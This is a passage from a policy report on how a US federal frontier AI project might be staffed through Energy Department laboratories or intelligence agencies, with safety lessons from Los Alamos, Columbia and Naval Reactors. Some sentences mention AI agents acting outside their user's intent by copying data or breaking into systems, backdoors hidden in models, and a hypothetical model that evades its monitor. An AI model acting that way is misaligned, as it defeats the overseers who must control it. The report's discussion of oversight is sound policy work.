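The department already has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery by connecting AI models, supercomputers, data and laboratory instruments. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, leads it. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only national laboratory the government runs itself, says the programme will draw on about 40,000 of the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff.

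That number covers almost everyone with a technical job, from chemists to reactor engineers, so it can't be used to estimate how many people can train a large model. The Institute for Law & AI described the laboratories' AI teams as generally small and overextended. In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was still asking companies and universities how to build a skilled AI workforce for the mission. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Gil wants more students to learn both physical science and computing and to rotate through the laboratories. This would help in several years, but not with a project that starts in 2027.

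Companies supply much of the department's AI. It signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2026). New machines also come from partnerships, with AMD for Lux and with Oracle and Nvidia for Equinox and Solstice (Department of Energy, 2026). When the department announced Solstice, it planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips, enough for serious work on large models.

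Most of the mission's work differs from training a frontier model. Its projects include simulating reactors and the electricity grid, and speeding up permits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that off-the-shelf language models alone would not be enough for these goals. Laboratory staff therefore have to combine models with simulations and experimental data, and are learning a great deal about using AI in science. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reported that the first funding round for the American Science Cloud, a platform that shares the mission's models and computers, gave 342 organisations access.

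Budget fights have made some of these jobs look insecure. Utility Dive reported that in July 2025 a group supporting the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said it had heard informally that more than 1,000 people there could lose their jobs. According to E&E News' *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs*, the administration had proposed cutting that laboratory's budget by over 30% while raising those of Los Alamos and Livermore, though Wright later backed away from the cuts. AIP reported that Representative Deborah Ross accused the administration of having "fired world-class scientists".

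The laboratories do not publish how many AI staff they have lost to companies. The pay gap alone makes some losses likely, particularly among younger people who have learned to run large training jobs. A useful first step for a lead agency would be to ask each laboratory how many of its machine-learning staff left in the past two years and where they went.

### What the government cannot hand over

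Federal law and procurement rules reserve "inherently governmental" functions for officials. These are functions so closely tied to the public interest that a contractor should not perform them, such as setting policy, deciding how to spend public money, awarding federal contracts and directing federal employees. A laboratory could test a model and recommend that the government restrict access to it, but an official would have to make any binding decision.

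The line between recommending and deciding is clear on paper, but it blurs when an official signs a recommendation without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. The Department of Energy's *Management System*, an older guide, lists signing permits as the facility's owner among the jobs of federal staff. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be approving the start of a large training run, and the person who signs should know what could go wrong.

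Organisational conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Procurement rules recognise three main kinds: a contractor may have to judge its own work or a rival's, may write requirements that favour its own products, or may learn competitors' secrets through its government role. If OpenAI ran a national laboratory that also tested models from Google and Anthropic, it could face all three. The FFRDC rules would also bar it from using its position to compete. University and non-profit contractors have fewer of these conflicts, which is one reason the department has relied on them, but they also know less about training frontier models.

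Partnerships with AI companies create a milder version of the same problem. In 2025, for example, Los Alamos agreed to run an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer. A laboratory that depends on a company for its daily tools may be slower to publish embarrassing test results about them. The department could reduce this risk by assigning the tests to a laboratory run by a different contractor.

The government also needs enough experts of its own to judge the contractor, but the trend has been toward fewer checks by officials. Wright's 2025 order raised the cost threshold for the department's review process for laboratory construction projects from $50 million to $300 million. It also required fewer independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. By July 2026 the Office of Science had let laboratory directors approve the main stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories,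 according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). Wagner's argument for this is reasonable, since an ordinary office building does not need as much scrutiny as a particle accelerator. But Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur pointed out that projects making up 53% of the department's portfolio were already missing cost or schedule targets, Zhang reported.

Staff cuts could further reduce oversight. An internal document from 2025 listed about 7,000 of the department's nearly 16,000 federal positions as nonessential, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration prepares for broad layoffs at Department of Energy*. The list was a plan and did not record actual dismissals. The people at risk were federal employees, including some who supervise contractors.

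Good supervisors are hard to find because officials who check a contractor's work earn federal salaries. Critical position pay would be much better suited to hiring these supervisors than to hiring a whole research staff. Hiring 40 experts at $400,000 each to oversee a 1,000-person laboratory would cost $16 million a year in salaries and use 40 of the roughly 335 posts that the investment programmes leave free. Some of the experts would also have to sell their AI shares.

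### The case for the laboratories

The laboratories already have guarded sites, staff with Q clearances, and engineers who run some of the world's largest computers, all of which another agency would need years to acquire. Their weapons scientists can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb would work, which is nearly impossible for anyone without access to Restricted Data. The contractors that operate the laboratories can also offer permanent jobs at salaries that most agencies cannot match.

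The ethics rules would also be easier for researchers from industry, who could usually keep $5 million in AI shares. The contractor's own rules might keep them out of tests of the company whose shares they hold, but not out of the rest of the project. Professors could join part-time. Under Fermilab's terms, a university can keep paying someone who works two days a week at the laboratory and recover two-fifths of the salary, benefits and overhead.

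The main objection to the laboratories is that none has trained a model that competes with the best commercial ones, though some have done related work. In speed tests in 2023, Oak Ridge researchers ran the training of a trillion-parameter model efficiently on thousands of the Frontier supercomputer's processors, but they did not train the model to completion. Argonne has been building models for science on its Aurora supercomputer.

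This experience covers dividing a huge calculation among many processors and recovering when some of them fail, which is perhaps the most transferable part of the job. It covers much less of what the companies have learned since: which data to use, how to turn a raw model into a reliable agent through reinforcement learning, and which promising ideas do not work at scale. Little of this is in published papers, so a laboratory would have to hire people who know it or repeat many of the companies' mistakes.

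Los Alamos is a limited precedent for hiring AI researchers. It also started with no experience of its task, and it succeeded by recruiting outstanding people from universities. But nobody else in the country was building an atomic bomb, so physicists who wanted to work on one had no better option. AI researchers today can do similar work at a company for several times the pay. To attract them, the laboratories would have to rely on their mission and on computing power that matched the companies'.

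The department might use the model better by creating a new laboratory than by giving the project to an old one. It approves a contractor's pay system at the start, so a new laboratory could base its salaries on those of AI companies without having to explain to thousands of existing staff why newcomers earned twice as much. The department could choose a contractor for its ability to recruit from the industry, and put the laboratory next to Argonne or Oak Ridge to share their engineers and power supply.

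A new AI laboratory would take time to set up. Fermilab's new contractor needed three months to take over a laboratory that already had its staff. A new laboratory would have to hire almost everyone, probably after a contract competition lasting most of a year. If the work could not wait, the department could start with a small team at an existing laboratory and move it later, provided that the first contract specified who would employ the team after the move.

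## The intelligence agencies

The main intelligence agencies rarely separate staff on open work from staff on secret work. A national laboratory can do this by putting a foreign researcher on open work in one building and keeping weapons secrets in another. Almost everyone at the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, needs a Top Secret clearance, SCI access and a polygraph test. Both agencies hire outside the competitive service and can pay some scientists more than the standard scale allows. For most AI researchers, though, the vetting and secrecy would matter more than the pay rules.

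### Hiring outside the competitive service

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and uses the Defense Civilian Intelligence Personnel System, which also covers the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the intelligence branches of the military services. Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary create positions in these organizations in the excepted service, so an NSA manager who meets a promising doctoral student at a conference can move straight to interviews and an offer.

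Pay is less flexible, because the same law requires the department to set salaries in line with its comparable jobs and apply the same maximums. Most staff are on grades that match the General Schedule and cannot earn more than $197,200. Senior technical experts can earn up to $228,000, like ST researchers elsewhere. New employees normally serve a two-year trial period.

The CIA has more freedom to hire and fire. A 1949 law lets it hire without the usual limits on whom an agency may employ, and its director can dismiss any employee when that seems advisable in the national interest. The CIA does not publish its full pay rules, but the salaries in its job adverts have generally been below the General Schedule cap, which suggests that most of its staff are on a similar scale with the same cap. The 1949 law also lets the government admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents for intelligence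 purposes. That could bring a valuable foreign researcher to the United States quickly, but a permanent resident can't hold a Top Secret clearance.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 intelligence organisations, can use the CIA's personnel powers for its own staff. Other agencies may also lend employees to an intelligence agency for up to three years without reimbursement, according to GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. ODNI could therefore assemble a small cleared AI team in weeks, although every loan would leave a gap at the lending agency.

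### Higher pay for scientists and engineers

Section 113B of the National Security Act lets the head of each intelligence agency raise pay for categories of science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs. The new minimum can be up to 30% above the old maximum, not counting locality pay, but no rate can exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, according to PolicyRisk's *Special Pay Authority for Science, Technology, Engineering, or Mathematics Positions*. Since 2023, an agency can give the higher rates to no more than 50 people or 5% of its full-time posts, whichever is greater.

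This helps younger engineers most. At a grade equivalent to GS-12, the old maximum without locality pay is about $99,400, so an agency could start a recruit at about $129,000, compared with the usual starting salary of about $102,400 in Washington. A senior researcher at the top grade could start at $197,200 instead of about $169,000, but would then have no room for a raise.

Only the NSA can pay more under section 113B, and only for its cyber mission. Its director can pay up to EX-II for posts that carry out that mission, and up to the vice president's salary for as many as 100 people certified to the defence secretary by name. Bonuses and allowances count toward the same limit, so someone on the highest salary can't receive any. Congress also barred the Cyber Excepted Service and the DHS cyber system from using those 100 salaries to justify raising their own.

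A different part of the National Security Act works like critical position pay. The director of national intelligence, in coordination with OPM and the White House budget office, can let an agency exceed the normal pay ceilings for a post that needs extremely high expertise. Pay under this provision is usually capped at EX-II, but the director can approve up to EX-I and the president can approve more. The provision has no equivalent of the government-wide limit of 800 posts.

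| Pay rule | Highest salary in 2026 | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defence intelligence grades | $197,200 | none |
| Section 113B, science and engineering rates | $197,200 | 50 people or 5% of posts |
| Section 113B, NSA cyber posts | $228,000 | none stated |
| Section 113B, named NSA cyber experts | $292,300 | 100 |
| Critical posts approved by the intelligence director | $253,100, or more with the president's approval | none stated |

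Suppose the NSA hired the 300 senior researchers from the earlier example and could show that they all worked on its cyber mission. It could pay 100 of them $292,300 each and the rest $228,000 each, for a total of about $74.8 million a year. The average would be about $249,400, slightly less than EX-I. Researchers who secured model weights or measured a model's hacking ability would probably count as working on the cyber mission. Those who trained a general model would stay under the ordinary cap unless the intelligence director gave approval.

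It is unclear how many people earn these salaries now. The law required each agency to tell the congressional intelligence committees by March 2020 what its special rates were and how many posts would receive them, but those reports are not public.

### A recruit's route through full-scope vetting

If the NSA chose the senior researcher from the private AI laboratory, it would first make a conditional offer, which stands only if the researcher passes every later check. The researcher would fill in the usual clearance questionnaire, and investigators would begin interviews. Full-scope vetting then adds a polygraph test and a medical or psychological assessment.

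In a polygraph test, an examiner records an applicant's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while the applicant answers questions they have already discussed. ClearanceJobs (2015) described two main kinds. The counterintelligence test covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unreported foreign contacts and misuse of government computers. The expanded test adds crime, drug use and lying on security forms. Applicants to the NSA and the CIA normally face both sets of questions, and an examiner can order a further test on a particular problem. A researcher with a dozen Chinese co-authors might need a long conversation about foreign contacts before the test.

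The polygraph is a poor way to find spies because they are so rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. Even assuming generously high accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient threshold would fail fewer innocent people, but most of the spies would pass. Defenders of the polygraph point out that it also deters some dishonest applicants and prompts others to confess, which the calculation leaves out.

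Those errors can keep an honest applicant from being hired. HSToday reported that the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a sample of 12 cases and found that the FBI had followed its policy of making no offer to applicants whose results remained unresolved. Existing FBI employees with unresolved results generally kept their access during investigations, which took nearly a year on average.

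Congress also asked the intelligence community's inspector general whether the agencies could run enough polygraphs to meet their annual hiring needs, and whether alternatives worked. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Administration of Polygraphs in the Intelligence Community* (2023) discloses that the review made three recommendations but does not say what they were.

The agencies also check for conditions that could affect judgement or reliability. The CIA requires a physical and mental examination, and NSA applicants usually take a written psychological test and talk to a psychologist. An adjudicator then weighs the whole file and decides whether to grant the clearance and SCI access. A researcher who is approved gets a final offer, signs a lifelong secrecy agreement and receives briefings on the programmes the job involves.

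In 2021 the CIA set a goal of cutting its average hiring time to 180 days within two years, well below the 9 to 12 months that the intelligence agencies publish. It does not appear to have published a result.

Even the published average is unreliable. In 2023 the inspector general examined seven intelligence organisations and found that several did not accurately record or report how long clearances took, according to GAO. They also calculated the times in different ways. An agency that started counting when investigators received the file would look faster than one that started at the conditional offer, even if recruits waited just as long at both. In IC IG news, the inspector general called the problems systemic and said they made the data less useful to Congress.

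The wait for a clearance is harder to ease here than at a civilian agency because few NSA or CIA jobs include months of unclassified work that new hires could do in the meantime. In the earlier illustration of 100 researchers, 54 were citizens willing to apply for a clearance. If a tenth of them failed or abandoned the extra tests, about 49 would be left, and most would wait in their old jobs for the better part of a year.

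### What is public about AI staff

The NSA's best-known AI team is the AI Security Center, which then-director General Paul Nakasone announced in September 2023 (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). It develops evaluation methods and good practice so that military and intelligence agencies and defence companies can adopt AI safely, according to an article on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. FedScoop's undated profile *Tahira Mammen* names Mammen as the team's head.

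The team is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. In October 2026 it joined CAISSI, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their user's intent, for example by copying sensitive data or breaking into other systems (NSA (2026)). The NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of AI models. Its deputy director would not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

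The agency is also creating a larger AI organisation. In September, General Joshua Rudd, the director, announced to staff a plan to replace its directorates with five mission centres, including one for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency had chosen some of the centres' chiefs, including the one for AI. How the new centre and the existing security team will divide people and work is not public.

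ODNI's research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funds outside teams much as DARPA does. Its TrojAI programme, for instance, paid researchers to find ways to detect backdoors hidden in AI models. Like DARPA, IARPA has no in-house team that trains large models.

Other intelligence agencies mostly seem to be learning to use AI. The CIA reorganised its technology offices in mid-2026, partly to buy commercial technology faster, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). NGA, which analyses satellite images, wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining current employees (Novelly, *Want to join NGA?*, 2026).

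Outsiders can't find out how many machine-learning researchers any of these agencies employs, how many of them have trained a large model, what they earn, how many leave each year, or how many recruits fail the polygraph. The 1949 law exempts the CIA from disclosing its staff numbers and salaries, and a 1959 law does the same for the NSA. Claims about how much AI talent the NSA has are therefore mostly guesswork.

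The evidence is better on whether these agencies secretly have frontier models of their own. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and later moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen wrote in a contribution to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that US national security agencies depend on technology the country "did not design, cannot replicate". Someone in that job would probably have known if the government had a secret model that rivaled the companies' models. But Nguyen lost access to classified information in August 2025, about ten months before writing this, so the remark is weaker evidence about anything more recent.

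### Cuts, departures and new leaders

The New York Times reported that Nguyen was one of 37 current and former officials whose clearances Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked that month. Intelligence officers can't do their jobs without a clearance, and courts rarely review the merits of decisions to revoke one. A frontier researcher considering an NSA job might notice how easily the agency lost one of its most senior AI specialists.

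President Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and Lieutenant General William Hartman served as acting director, The Record reported. The agency went almost a year without a permanent director, and several senior officials left, according to a later article in The Record. Tim Kosiba became deputy director in January 2026, and the Senate confirmed Rudd as director in March.

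By December 2025 the agency had also met its goal of cutting 2,000 people (Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025)). The total size of its workforce is secret, so the share cut is unknown. Gabbard announced in August 2025 that ODNI would shrink by more than 40%, and the Washington Post reported plans to cut about 1,200 CIA posts over several years.

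Some of the NSA cuts probably went too far, since the agency soon tried to reverse them. In September 2026 a former official told the Washington Post that managers were "begging people to come back, especially leaders", according to *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026). Rudd was also considering outsiders for the top posts in the mission centres, which displeased some staff. By November the agency was running a recruitment campaign, according to *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (Intelligence Online, 2026).

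The NSA wants the mission centres to be fully operational by January 2027, which is ambitious. Current and former officials told Matishak they consider the last reorganisation on this scale, about a decade ago, a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. The agency also abandoned another reorganisation plan it began in 2025. An AI project assigned to the NSA in early 2027 would need help from recruiters and security staff whose own offices had just changed.

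Retirements will create more vacancies. Nakasone, who is now on OpenAI's board, said the average age in the government's national security workforce is 47, 10% are under 30 and 13.5% could retire immediately (Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). These figures cover much more than the NSA, whose workforce may differ. Many of the NSA employees who could retire would be worth more to a contractor than to the agency.

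### Contractors inside the agencies

Contractors work beside government employees in most intelligence offices, often doing similar jobs. In 2008 ODNI estimated that these "core contractors" made up about 27% of the intelligence workforce and that each cost $207,000 a year, compared with $125,000 for a civilian government employee. ODNI does not appear to have published a comparable share since.

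Later attempts to count contractors have had problems. In 2014 GAO reviewed the contractor inventories of eight civilian intelligence organisations, including the CIA. In about a fifth of the records it checked, the amount of money committed was wrong by more than 10%.

Agencies use contractors partly because Congress limits their staff but gives them money for contracts. A contractor can supply cleared people soon after signing, and the agency can end the arrangement when the work stops. Agencies also say they need skills that no government employee has. This is surely true in some cases, but GAO examined 102 records that cited unique expertise as the reason for using contractors and found no support for that reason in the contract documents for 81 of them.

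The arrangement also encourages officials to leave. A clearance takes months to get but costs the worker nothing, and it makes an engineer more valuable to a company that needs to fill a contract. ODNI complained in its 2006 personnel plan that contractors recruited its trained and cleared staff and then "leased" them back at a much higher price. The CIA responded in 2007 with an 18-month ban on contractors supplying it with people who had resigned before retirement.

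If an employee costs the NSA $250,000 a year with benefits and the 2008 ratio still holds, the same person would cost about $414,000 as a contractor. If 40 engineers left and returned as contractors, the agency would pay about $6.6 million more a year for the same number of engineers. Raising their government salaries might be cheaper, but the pay ceilings limit how much the agency can raise them. A ban like the CIA's slows the movement of employees into contracting, though some of those engineers may then leave for companies that do no intelligence work.

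An AI effort could still use contractors well, because they offer much the same advantages on pay and AI shares as the Energy Department's laboratories. The NSA already has an unusually suitable model in the research centre that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit, runs for it. Mathematicians and computer scientists at the centre's sites in Princeton, La Jolla and Bowie work on classified problems for long periods outside the civil service. Expanding a centre like this would probably do less harm to retention than hiring individual researchers through rival companies, because its staff would have fewer reasons to move back and forth.

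Using contractors would not widen the pool of candidates much, since their employees need the same clearances to see the same secrets. Those employees can also leak them. Edward Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he copied a vast collection of NSA documents in 2013.

### What secrecy offers researchers and what it costs them

The NSA has one of the country's largest groups of mathematicians and knows a great deal about attacking and defending computer systems. Both would help a frontier project, because mathematicians can move into machine learning fairly easily, and someone who has spent 20 years breaking into foreign networks has a good idea of how a foreign government would try to steal model weights. Long careers also keep this knowledge in the agency, which two-year appointments from industry can't do.

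The intelligence agencies have a mixed record of guarding secrets. They already have secure buildings, isolated networks and staff who are used to strict rules, while frontier companies are still putting much of this in place. But after Snowden's leaks, an unidentified group published some of the NSA's hacking tools in 2016 and 2017, and a CIA programmer gave WikiLeaks a large collection of the CIA's own tools. A model's weights would be at least as tempting to steal. The agencies' experience would probably make them better than a new organisation at keeping outsiders away from the weights, but a trusted insider would remain a serious risk.

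The clearest drawback for a researcher is the loss of public credit. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now known as RSA. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently and published it a few years later, and GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. Few discoveries are that important, but a machine-learning researcher could leave after five years of secret work with almost nothing to show an employer. Former staff must also submit writing related to their work for review.

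Daily work would be less convenient too. Staff leave their phones and smartwatches outside secure rooms, and classified computers do not connect directly to the internet. Researchers at AI companies can use the newest coding agents and read the latest papers at the same desk, but an NSA researcher has to wait for someone to approve a tool or move it onto a classified network. Personal travel abroad, including visits to relatives, normally requires advance approval.

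Some researchers would also object to the mission. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to drop limits on the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, as Nguyen recounted. The NSA works under legal limits on surveillance of Americans, and many of its staff take them seriously, but an engineer who left a company because its limits on AI use were too weak would probably not apply there.

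The citizenship rule would probably exclude more people than any of these objections. In the earlier illustration, it removes 40 of the 100 researchers before the agency makes any offers. The NSA would lose much less if it kept to work that already attracts cleared citizens, such as testing models for hacking ability and protecting their weights, than if it tried to employ everyone needed to train a frontier model.

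## Staffing rules and safety: Los Alamos, the Space Shuttle and Naval Reactors

A lead agency that fills its posts must still run a hazardous project safely. Its personnel rules affect whether it has enough people who can recognise a danger, and whether those people can report one without risking their careers. Safety culture means the shared habits that affect whether staff notice and report hazards, and whether managers listen. Three older programmes offer good evidence about staffing and safety culture because outside investigators studied them closely: plutonium work at Los Alamos, the Space Shuttle, and the Navy's nuclear reactors.

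### Los Alamos loses its criticality engineers

Too much plutonium too close together can start a chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Criticality safety engineers prevent this by calculating how much material workers can keep in one place and what else they can keep near it. For years Los Alamos relied more on these engineers' experience than on written rules. In 2005 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, found that this fell short of the department's requirements.

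The new consortium took over the laboratory in 2006. Two months later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal watchdog, concluded that the criticality staff of ten needed to more than triple, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

In August 2011, Los Alamos technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, exceeding the limit for that workspace by about 25%. A supervisor noticed and told a technician to move the rods apart by hand. Everyone should have left the room instead, because water in the human body reflects neutrons and makes a chain reaction more likely. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality expert, told the Center for Public Integrity that senior managers delayed calling in the safety staff because they feared publicity.

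Most of the criticality team then left. Bowen said 12 of its 14 people left within about 18 months and blamed managers' attitudes. An Energy Department expert group also reported in April 2012 that the engineers had lost trust in their managers. An official from one of the companies in the consortium had told Bowen that the laboratory didn't need a criticality programme. The official did not respond to the Center's questions.

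Two members of the Safety Board's staff inspected the programme in May 2013. Kupferer and McComb (2013), in *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, counted two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors who did some of the work. The laboratory had calculated that it needed 17 analysts. Of its 513 operations with fissile material, 135 had no criticality safety evaluation, the written analysis of what could go wrong, which sets the limits for the work. The plutonium facility had already recorded 15 violations of criticality rules in 2013, as many as in all of 2012. Government inspectors, rather than the contractor, had found six of them.

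The laboratory's director halted the facility's programme work on 27 June 2013, and parts of it stayed shut for nearly four years. An internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day. At that rate, five days of the shutdown would have cost about as much as a year's salaries for all 17 analysts, even at $400,000 each. But money could not bring a quick recovery, because the expert group expected the laboratory to need three to five years to hire, train and qualify enough people.

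The departures left the laboratory with too few people to correct its unsafe practices, which had other causes and were in many cases years old. Pay does not seem to have been the main reason people left, so a higher salary ceiling alone would probably not have kept the team together.

### What the contractor's fee rewarded

The plan for fiscal year 2013, published by NNSA (2018), tied 70% of the consortium's performance fee to weapons work, other national security programmes and science. Another 20% depended on running the site, including safety, security, construction, finance and legal work. One of the four specific goals under that heading covered nuclear safety, including criticality safety. If NNSA had weighted the four equally, that goal would have determined about 5% of the fee.

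NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2013) identified "management inattention and delay" as the cause of the decline in criticality safety and a contributor to the shutdown. But NNSA rated the contractor's weapons work "very good", its science "excellent" and its site operations "satisfactory". The year before, the contractor had scored 68%, below the 80% required for a one-year extension, but received the extension through a waiver, according to POGO's *Nuclear Contractor’s Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. In 2015 NNSA proposed a fine of more than $500,000 over criticality safety, then dropped it.

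NNSA imposed the large penalty only after an accident. In February 2014, a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository and released radiation. The Associated Press (2014) reported that NNSA cut the contractor's fee for that year to $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million. NNSA also took back a contract extension, and a new contractor took over the laboratory in 2018.

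An AI laboratory run under a similar contract could lose its safety team in the same way while meeting every research target. The lead agency could reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of qualified safety staff and requiring the contractor to stop certain work if staffing fell below that number. The contractor would then have a reason to keep its safety staff before anything went wrong.

### Los Alamos since the shutdown

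Rebuilding the team took longer than the experts had expected. Around 2017 the laboratory needed 27 fully qualified criticality engineers but had 10, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Under the new contractor, the number of qualified engineers fell again, from 19 to 11 by the end of 2022, according to the DNFSB's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025).

The reviewers found no imminent hazard, but the workforce was inexperienced. Only 11% of the people who handled fissile material in the plutonium area, and 9% of their supervisors, had spent more than five years in the role. The weapons sites could usually hire replacements, but many of the new hires left after about five years. At Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, many senior workers said they had stayed mainly for a pension that new employees no longer get. Those who trained newcomers were tired of starting again each time one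 left. An AI project that hired people for two-year terms would have the same problem sooner.

The government's own supervisors are also short of staff. In May 2026 NNSA's office at Los Alamos had about 75% of its target staff and expected to lose several more people, many of whom oversaw safety, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). The target was out of date because NNSA had set it before the pace of work increased. In the same week, the laboratory's workers found a 2.84-litre container in a sealed workspace where the limit was 2.2 litres. It had been there for about two months, and earlier inspections had missed it. It is a good sign that the laboratory's own workers found the violation, which the laboratory put in the lowest risk category.

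The watchdog, the five-seat Safety Board, has also lost people. By December 2025 it had one member and no quorum, according to Shetty (2025) in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, although its inspectors kept working.

### Staff cuts and dependent safety officers on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's organisational culture was as much to blame for the accident as the foam was.

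NASA had cut its own shuttle staff much faster than its contractors' staff:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractor employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |

In 1996 NASA gave most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The company took over many inspections that NASA employees had done, and NASA cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, but it also kept 35% of any savings. As experienced NASA engineers moved to other jobs, the agency depended more on the contractor to find problems and had fewer people who could judge whether the company had found them all.

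NASA's remaining safety officers depended on the programme they checked. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's space centres, so its managers decided how much safety work to pay for. One official at the Johnson Space Center both advised the programme on safety and ran a safety review of it for headquarters, and so had to judge their own work. Congress's auditors had warned about the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA never changed it.

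Boeing's decision to move the analysis of debris damage from California to Houston contributed to the misjudgement of the foam strike. Few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate, and in October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase risk through the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from the California team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they used a computer model on debris 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for, and that nobody asked the California engineers for help. A lead agency that moved an AI team from San Francisco to New Mexico or Washington could also lose its experienced members.

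Several officials had objected to the changes in the 1990s. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, argued against moving its management to Johnson and resigned when he lost. José Garcia, a senior engineer, wrote to President Clinton that the loss of independent checks was the biggest threat to crews since the Challenger disaster of 1986. Roy Bridges, director of the Kennedy Space Center, threatened to resign over cuts to safety staff. In 2000 NASA stopped the cuts and began to hire again. These people could speak openly and their superiors knew what they thought, but they lacked the authority to stop a decision, and whistleblower protection does not provide that authority.

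The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because Challenger broke apart before they began, and its managers had also grown used to a known fault. An outside review found in 1994 that the first reductions had not significantly affected the programme, and NASA's safety advisory panel concluded in 1996 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. The effects on safety took years to appear, so a lead agency should not treat a first year without safety problems as evidence that it has enough safety staff.

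### Naval Reactors

The accident board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department that designs, tests and supervises the reactors on American warships. By 2003 those reactors had run for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors and led it for three decades, personally interviewed officer candidates, and later directors have done the same. Officers who will operate reactors normally spend about six months in the classroom and another six on a training reactor before they join a ship. Senior headquarters staff regularly take field posts, so they know how the equipment and crews perform in practice.

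The director serves for at least eight years, a term that dates from an executive order Ronald Reagan issued as Rickover left in 1982. A director who expects to be there in eight years has more reason to fix a slow-growing problem, and a contractor cannot simply wait for a more agreeable successor. The US AI testing centre, by contrast, lost two leaders in 2026. However, a long term would also protect a poor director.

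Companies run the programme's design laboratories, but Naval Reactors has engineers who can check their work. Contractors put their technical recommendations in writing after review by other experts, and government engineers record their decisions in the same way. The office writes down the reason for every technical requirement, so a new engineer can find out why a safeguard exists before removing it.

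The accident board stressed two other differences from NASA. At Naval Reactors, the people responsible for technical requirements have their own authority and funding, separate from those of the managers who oversee cost and schedule. Leaders also ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees, managers have to look for the weaknesses themselves. NASA's shuttle managers had asked engineers to show that the foam was dangerous while refusing to obtain the photographs that might have shown it.

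NASA knew about these methods before the accident, but copying a good safety organisation takes much longer than studying one. It had begun a formal exchange with the Navy's submarine programmes in August 2002, and its staff visited Naval Reactors in 2003, according to NASA (2003).

The comparison with Naval Reactors is less conclusive than its safety record suggests, because the board chose the office for its success, and the office also had steady political support and a technology that changed slowly. Its record shows that strict selection, long service and strong technical authority can work together, but not how much each contributed.

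### Legal protection for people who object

Suppose a researcher on a federal AI project finds that a model can evade the system that monitors it, and a manager wants to keep training the model. How safely the researcher can object depends on who employs them.

Most career civil servants who have finished probation can challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal body. If they are punished for reporting a danger, they can also complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. Once they show that the report contributed to the dismissal, the agency loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

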